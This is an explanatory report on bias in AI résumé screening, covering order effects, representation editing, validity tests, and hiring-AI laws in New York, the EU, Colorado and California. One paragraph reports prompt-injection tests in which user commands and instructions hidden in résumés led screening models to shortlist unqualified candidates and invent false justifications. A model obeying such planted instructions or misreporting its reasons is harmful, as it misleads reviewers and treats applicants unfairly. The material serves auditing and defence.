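Shuffling the list addresses a separate problem, which is that a candidate's position can affect the model's verdict. With two candidates, the employer asks twice, swapping the order the second time, and calls a tie if the verdict changes. Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, and for sixty the only practical method is to average over a sample of random orders. In *Can AI Judge You?* the models favoured candidates who came later, whereas the ranking audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage for the first. A fixed correction for position would therefore reduce the bias in some models and worsen it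 in others.

Ties may be common. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the model, though the models were judging summaries, not people. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a preference for a place on the list from a preference for a label such as "A", so the employer should shuffle the labels separately from the order. Shuffling will not remove a bias against a name, because the name moves with the candidate.

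### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran the model on texts about Black and white people and averaged the lists for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race, and they found one for sex in the same way.

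While the model reads an application, the method moves each list to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction and leaves everything else alone:

new list = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the original list, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If the average position were 4 for one group and 2 for the other, an applicant at 3.8 and one at 2.1 would both move to 3.

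In four open-weight models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue was a college, which redaction of names would have missed. To measure the cost, the researchers used MMLU, a general test of knowledge:

| Model | Score before editing | Score after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
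| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss is small for three models and noticeable for the fourth. But MMLU does not measure how well a model picks candidates, and that ability could have changed by more or less. The method covered only two races and two sexes, and the prompts contained no detailed job descriptions. It has the best evidence of reducing bias in realistic prompts among the fixes here, but the hotel owner can't use it because it requires access to the model's internal workings, which only the developer has for a closed model like ChatGPT.

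### Whether the screener chooses well

A check of selection rates by group cannot measure validity, which is the extent to which a selection method responds to what matters for the job and ignores what doesn't. For example, a screener that picked candidates at random would treat every group equally but choose badly.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one, two or three more relevant qualifications. They asked nine models to choose the better candidate or abstain. The ranges in the table cover résumés generated by two models.

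| Model | One extra qualification | Two extra | Three extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% correct | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems no better than a coin toss on the closest pairs, but 94% of its errors were refusals to choose. These refusals do little harm if a person then makes the decision, but a lot if the software treats them as rejections. The models' average accuracy was 9 points lower on real résumés from an online forum. Newer models may do better, but an employer who picks a small or old model to save money should expect accuracy nearer the bottom of the table.

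Many models chose one candidate even when the two were equally qualified, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When forced to choose, they picked white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against older biases may have overcorrected, but they did not test that explanation.

Neither this study nor *Can AI Judge You?* tracked how people performed once hired. Failing these tests makes a model unfit to screen applicants, but a model may pass them and still be poor at predicting who will do the work well.

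### Checks an organisation can make

In January 2023 the US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework. This voluntary guide groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers most of the common organisational checks, though in general terms.

| Check | In NIST's 2023 framework? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI uses | Yes | Registers can miss staff who use free chatbots |
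| Named owner for each use | Yes, as clear roles and responsibilities | Little direct evidence |
| Testing before use | Yes | Audits repeatedly find bias and errors |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Partly, as documentation | They exposed the reasons behind the humanities grant cancellations |
| Monitoring of outcomes | Yes | Amsterdam's pilot revealed a bias that earlier tests had missed |
| Notice to the people affected | Partly, as transparency | Applicants can't challenge a tool they don't know about |
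| Appeal | Yes | Job-seekers value it, but its effect on errors is unclear |

No trials seem to compare similar organisations with and without a register of AI tools or a named owner. The case for both measures is practical, because an organisation cannot test a tool it has not listed, and someone must have the authority to switch the tool off.

An organisation also has to control who can change the rules. In *Can AI Judge You?*, an ordinary user told the model to waive an essential requirement and shortlist a candidate. The models followed this instruction about 65% of the time. Stating each user's permissions in the prompt and marking the user's text as separate reduced this to about 1%. Applicants can also hide instructions in a résumé. Without protection, these succeeded up to about 96% of the time. The best defences brought this below 6%, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed hidden instructions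 under a defence that worked for other models.

In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the researchers found a new fault in the model's justification, such as marking a missing qualification as met. A log that contains only the decision and the model's reasons could therefore mislead a reviewer. Logs should also include the original application, the full prompt, the model version and any exception a manager approved.

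### What AI providers' terms forbid

AI companies restrict some of these uses by contract. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic did not permit automated decisions in the high-risk cases they studied. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas like employment, housing and credit without human review. Google's generative AI policy has a similar rule about human supervision. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires human review and disclosure for several high-risk uses, including hiring, but these requirements cover only services that consumers use directly, not dealings between businesses.

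A provider can suspend customers who break these rules, but it will struggle to identify them. It may see a prompt that asks for a ranking of sixty résumés, but it can't see whether the hotel owner then read them. It also can't easily tell careful review from quick approval, and reviewers often follow a biased recommendation anyway. Some managers in Resume Builder's poll regularly let AI make decisions about their staff without human input, which suggests that some users ignore such terms or have never read them.

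Rejected applicants are not parties to the contract, so they usually cannot enforce it. Some open-weight licences contain similar restrictions, but developers have even less chance of enforcing them.

### A 40-person firm with 300 applicants

Suppose that a firm with 40 employees advertises one job, receives 300 applications and wants a chatbot to shortlist about 30. It should first write down the essential requirements and decide who is responsible for the shortlist. It can then run these tests, using old or invented applications so that it doesn't expose real applicants' details:

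| Question | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model notice what matters? | Remove one essential requirement from each of 50 suitable applications | It still marks the requirement as met |
| Is it consistent? | Submit the same applications several times, in different orders | The shortlist changes |
| Does identity affect the result? | Change names, then dialect, languages and signs of disability | Decisions change mostly in one direction |
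| Can an applicant manipulate it? | Hide an instruction in a résumé | The model obeys |

After the real shortlisting, someone should read 30 randomly chosen rejections without seeing the model's reasons. If all 30 were right, up to about one in ten of the 270 rejections could still plausibly be wrong.

The firm might also hope to detect bias by comparing the results for men and women. Say that there are 150 of each, and the chatbot shortlists 18 men (12%) and 15 women (10%). The gap is two percentage points, or three people. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

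√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 150 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

A gap must be about twice its standard error, or roughly 7 points, to be statistically significant. If the model really did have a two-point bias, a comparison of this size would detect it only about 9% of the time. For the usual target of an 80% chance, the firm would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800 applicants of each sex,

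or about 7,700 in all, some 25 times as many as it has. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection.

A paired test needs fewer applications because the two copies have identical qualifications. If changing the name altered the decision in 5% of pairs, the firm would need about 1,000 pairs to have the same chance of detecting a two-point gap. With 300 pairs, the chance is about one in three. Reading 2,000 short résumés with OpenAI's cheapest model would cost about 40 cents, so the main burden is the time needed to prepare a varied set of applications and check the results. Testing more names on the same 300 applications would help less than adding new applications.

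Reading all 300 real applications at two minutes each would take one person ten hours. For a single vacancy, that may be quicker than testing the chatbot properly. Testing makes more sense for a firm that hires often with the same prompt, though it would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

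## Laws against biased automated decisions, and the record of compliance

A firm that advertises one job a year has little commercial reason to test its chatbot for bias, and rejected applicants cannot force it to. Lawmakers have tried several approaches to give firms a reason, and these differ mainly in what they require of the deployer.

| Approach | What the deployer must do | Applies from | Record of compliance |
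|---|---|---|---|
| Published audits (New York City) | Pay for a yearly bias audit, post a summary and tell candidates | July 2023 | Researchers found few audits |
| Duties set before use (EU AI Act) | Appoint trained overseers, keep logs and, in some cases, assess the effect on people's rights | December 2027 for most hiring, credit and benefits systems | None yet |
| Notice and appeal (Colorado) | Tell people, explain bad outcomes, correct data and offer human review | January 2027 | None yet |
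| Notice and review of dismissals (California) | Have a person corroborate the decision and tell the employee | July 2027 | None yet |
| General discrimination law (United States) | Avoid discrimination, whatever tool is in use | 1960s | Lawsuits, but no compliance rate |

### Published audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool, then post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualities the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another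 law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, as in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The hope was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would buy fairer tools to avoid losing applicants.

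In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job-seekers and looked for these documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. If the hotel were in Manhattan, its owner could avoid the law by giving the chatbot's ranking no more weight than applicants' experience, and no outsider could check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", in which a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers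 its tool exempt, has put the report somewhere hard to find on its website, or is ignoring the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published audit with a low impact ratio would help applicants' lawyers in a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a full year. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing them, which may be why 96% of the impact ratios in the early audits were above 0.8.

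### What the audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all of that software scores people, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

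The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. Applicants would struggle to use these records to compare employers or see whether a tool was improving.

Most of the published results did not suggest a breach of the four-fifths rule. However, many applicants don't state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the missing data could often hide a breach. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants, 400 of whom did not state their sex:

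| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 150 of 300 (50%) | 129 of 300 (43%) | 0.86 |
| Did not state it | 110 of 200 (55%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.55 |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 189 of 500 (38%) | 0.73 |

The auditor sees only the first row and reports a comfortable 0.86. The true ratio is 0.73.

Another weakness is that audits of scoring tools compare the share of each group that scored above the median, though few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. Eightfold's comparison of its Match Score with general LLMs also used a median cut-off, so its ratios may miss differences near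 the top of the list.

Audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so an employer could publish an audit showing no bias even if the tool rejected everyone over 55. Industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 (report 2024-N-6). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the summary (Timko and Schmidt,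 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more diligent. The comparison does not show how many of the employers that published nothing were required to have an audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors posing as complainants called the city's public helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The person who answered one call told the auditor to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would miss many cases, because applicants who never saw a notice do not know there is anything to complain about.

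In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Without that work, the lack of evidence does little to show how many employers comply.

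An employer's financial incentive to comply depends on how likely the city is to detect a violation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the city would fine a violator for 30 days, or $45,000. An employer weighing only these sums would pay for the audit if the chance of a fine exceeded 20,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 44%. The audit price is invented, but under the enforcement the Comptroller described, it would have to be very low for compliance to cost less than the expected fine.

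That enforcement may now be changing. The department has a bigger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Pricing and subscriptions are also priorities, so investigators will have to divide their time. Researchers could repeat Gerchick and colleagues' search in a year and use the number of audits to judge whether employers had noticed the change in enforcement.

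### Duties before use in the European Union

New York's law requires employers to measure bias and publish the result. The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build and run AI systems, starting before a system is used to make decisions about people. The Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their purpose, including those used to recruit and manage workers, score credit, assess students and decide on public benefits.

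Developers of these systems must use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and must examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must design the systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

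Some deployers must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers. Anyone seriously affected by a high-risk decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

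These duties match several findings on human review. The Act requires reviewers to have authority and training, which the acting chair in the humanities case would have needed. It also expects designers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. This may not help much, since the professionals in Italy and Germany followed a biased AI as often as a fair one despite a warning.

None of this applies yet to hiring software. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also banned image-abuse tools. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk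 system, so it is probably delayed too. The EU's data protection law still restricts decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone.

The duties were delayed because the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The European Commission proposed to start the duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available, but the Council and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates let businesses plan, but the standards might still not be ready by then.

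Many systems may never have to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design. The rule could discourage vendors from making major changes to reduce bias, because such changes might bring all the duties into force.

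The amendment also eases a restriction on testing for bias. Checking whether a tool rejects more members of an ethnic minority requires data on applicants' ethnicity, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to developers of other systems. They may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. They must limit access and reuse, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not require anyone to test for bias.

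The Act is hard to apply to general chatbots. A hotel owner in Lisbon who uses one to rank job applicants is putting it to a high-risk use that its developer may not have intended. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, including the technical documentation. If typing a prompt counts as changing the purpose, the owner would have duties that only a software company could fulfil. Otherwise, the most casual uses of AI in hiring may escape the strictest rules.

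### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The state postponed the law, then repealed it on 14 May 2026 before it took effect.

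Industry opposed the law from the start. Critics called its requirements unworkable and said they would burden small companies most. Even Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, warned of a "complex compliance regime". In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case. Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that this was the first time the federal government had joined a challenge to a state AI law. President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws.

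The replacement, SB26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the annual assessments and the risk programme, and keeps or adds rights for individuals:

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Yes | No |
| Tell people that the system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
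| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new, but the 2024 law had already provided for it in appeals.

The new law sets unusually demanding requirements for human review. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. The kind of approval Fox gave ChatGPT's answers in the humanities case would not meet this standard. The required review resembles the conditions at Jobindex, where recruiters read the underlying CVs and corrected part of the AI's skew.

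But the review happens only after a bad outcome, and only if the person asks. If 270 people receive rejections and 5% of them ask, the firm reviews about 14 decisions. Those 14 people may get fairer treatment, but the other 256 rejections stand and the tool stays the same. People can correct factual errors in their data, but they have no right to correct a score or a prediction. The law also does not require anyone to compare results between groups, so a deployer could honour every request and never learn that its tool was biased.

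The law's scope leaves other gaps. It covers software that ranks people or otherwise has more than a trivial effect on the outcome, but excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. Such a tool might therefore fall outside the law even in a case like the invented social-care one described earlier, where the two summaries determined who got the last place. A developer is also exempt if it doesn't know about a customer's use. A hotel owner in Denver would therefore owe applicants a notice and an explanation, but OpenAI would not have to supply the documents that could help the owner write them.

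Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a business that breaks the law will usually get 60 days to fix the violation before facing enforcement. In lawsuits under Colorado's separate discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct. Unlike the notice rules, this gives developers a reason to care about bias.

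The start date could still be delayed. Levi and Ghaemmaghami say the attorney general must first finish writing the detailed rules. In May, xAI had also signalled that it would ask for a new injunction, and the court had barred enforcement until two weeks after it ruled on that request.

### California's rules and SB 947

Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have specified how the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. If an applicant sues, evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count for or against it. An audit in New York mainly exposes an employer to lawsuits, but one in California may also help the employer defend against them. Separate regulations from the state's privacy agency require larger businesses to offer notice, access and, in many cases,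 an opt-out by January 2027.

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, deals with discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 but signed this one on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026). Unions had tied their support for any presidential run by Newsom to nine AI bills, and won seven (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

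California's No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to decide to fire someone. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI for that decision. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system must have a person corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The employee must then receive a written notice that AI was the primary basis, a description of the data it used and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026).

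The practice this law addresses seems to exist, since 39% of managers in Resume Builder's poll said they used AI to determine dismissals. Making the reviewer consult other records should also work better than asking for a signature. But the word "corroborate" encourages the reviewer to look for supporting evidence, and most personnel files contain some criticism. The word "primarily" creates the same loophole as in New York, since a manager can say the AI was only one factor among several. The law does not cover applicants, who must rely on the state's other rules.

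### The Justice Department's case against disparate impact

General discrimination law holds deployers responsible for the results of their software but doesn't require any specific practices in using it. Disparate impact is the part of that law best suited to models that are unintentionally biased. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

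The opinion argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate by race. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so if a statistical gap can make an employer liable, the safest response is to adjust decisions by race until the gap disappears. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters did best and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself racial discrimination. The opinion concludes that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government also cannot push employers to do so.

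The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the doctrine as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, so a practice would be unlawful only if it reflects a significant likelihood of deliberate discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Complainants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works as well and costs no more.

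The opinion also criticizes the validation studies that the 1978 guidelines expect from employers whose selection methods have an adverse impact. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study and argues that most employers find the requirements incomprehensible. In the Justice Department's announcement, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the EEOC's approach "fosters the very discrimination its guidelines seek to address".

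Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replied in September that the law protects workers of every race and both sexes, forbids only unjustified disparities, and does not force employers to favour anyone. She also rejected the opinion's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts drawn deliberately by race, because the employment rules are neutral. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991 by large majorities.

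Burrows's main example is a 2021 settlement with a trucking company that had rejected women as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows argues that the same question, whether a screening test measures what the job requires, is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check that AI tools work.

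Both sides agree that the law protects white men as well as minorities. They disagree about what employers do when they find a gap. Whether an employer then treats applicants differently by race depends on the remedy. Amsterdam weighted past cases by nationality, and an American employer who weighted them by race would be doing what the opinion condemns. Redacting names or dropping a requirement unrelated to the job treats every applicant alike. The opinion therefore has a stronger case against weighting by race than against measuring the gap.

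The test of hidden intent works poorly for LLMs. The hotel owner doesn't wish to discriminate, so a search for concealed motives would find none, even if the chatbot's bias had kept a qualified applicant from getting an interview. The Office of Legal Counsel could respond that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. But in a name audit the model treats otherwise identical candidates differently, and it is unsettled whether American law would attribute that treatment to an employer who didn't know about it.

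### Claims that survive the opinion

The Justice Department's opinion did not change the statute and does not bind the courts. Private applicants can still sue for disparate impact, and states can still enforce their own laws, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. A footnote excludes the separate law on age discrimination, so the opinion does not directly affect the main collective claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

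Meanwhile, state law is growing. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

The larger change is in federal enforcement, where the EEOC has stopped using the disparate-impact theory. Applicants without lawyers have therefore lost a public body that could have investigated their claims. Employers may also measure bias less. Labour economists quoted in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) said that fewer new clients had sought broad bias audits in recent years, though this is the impression of a few consultants and the decline began before the opinion. Others still advise employers to collect the data, because employers may need it in court.

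The EEOC has also proposed ending the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. New York's law uses the race and sex categories in those reports, so the city might have to write its own categories.

No one has a compliance rate for general discrimination law, because an employer can break it without filing or omitting any document. The best substitute is a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, which found that large employers still contacted Black applicants less often than white applicants more than fifty years after Congress banned racial discrimination in hiring. The law did not end discrimination, though it may have reduced it a great deal.

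### Cost, uncertainty and hidden harm

Businesses object to the cost of these laws and to uncertainty about what they require. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of rules for employers in the state. A company that hires across the country may have to provide an audit in New York, a notice in Illinois and an explanation in Colorado for the same tool. Each law defines the tool differently. Two of the largest, the EU's and Colorado's, changed before they applied, so companies that prepared early may have spent money on duties that no longer exist.

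The cost argument is strongest for small employers. The 40-person firm in the earlier example would need about 7,700 applicants to detect a two-point gap reliably, so it would learn almost nothing from a yearly audit of its own results. A vendor with thousands of customers could run a useful test at a small cost per customer, but New York City puts the whole duty on employers, partly because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction.

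Civil-rights advocates answer that the harm is hidden. Burrows warns that tools nobody has shown to predict performance can screen out capable people "quietly and at scale". On this view, the people harmed by weak rules cannot measure the harm, so it rarely appears in estimates of compliance costs.

New York's experience gives both sides some support. Employers paid for audits that applicants could hardly find and that omitted much of what mattered, which fits industry's view that the duty was badly designed. But the city also relied on complaints from people who could not know they had grounds to complain. Colorado's new law has the same weakness if deployers fail to send the notices, because applicants who get no notice will not ask for a review. The attorney general could check whether deployers comply by applying for jobs under invented names and counting the notices that arrive.
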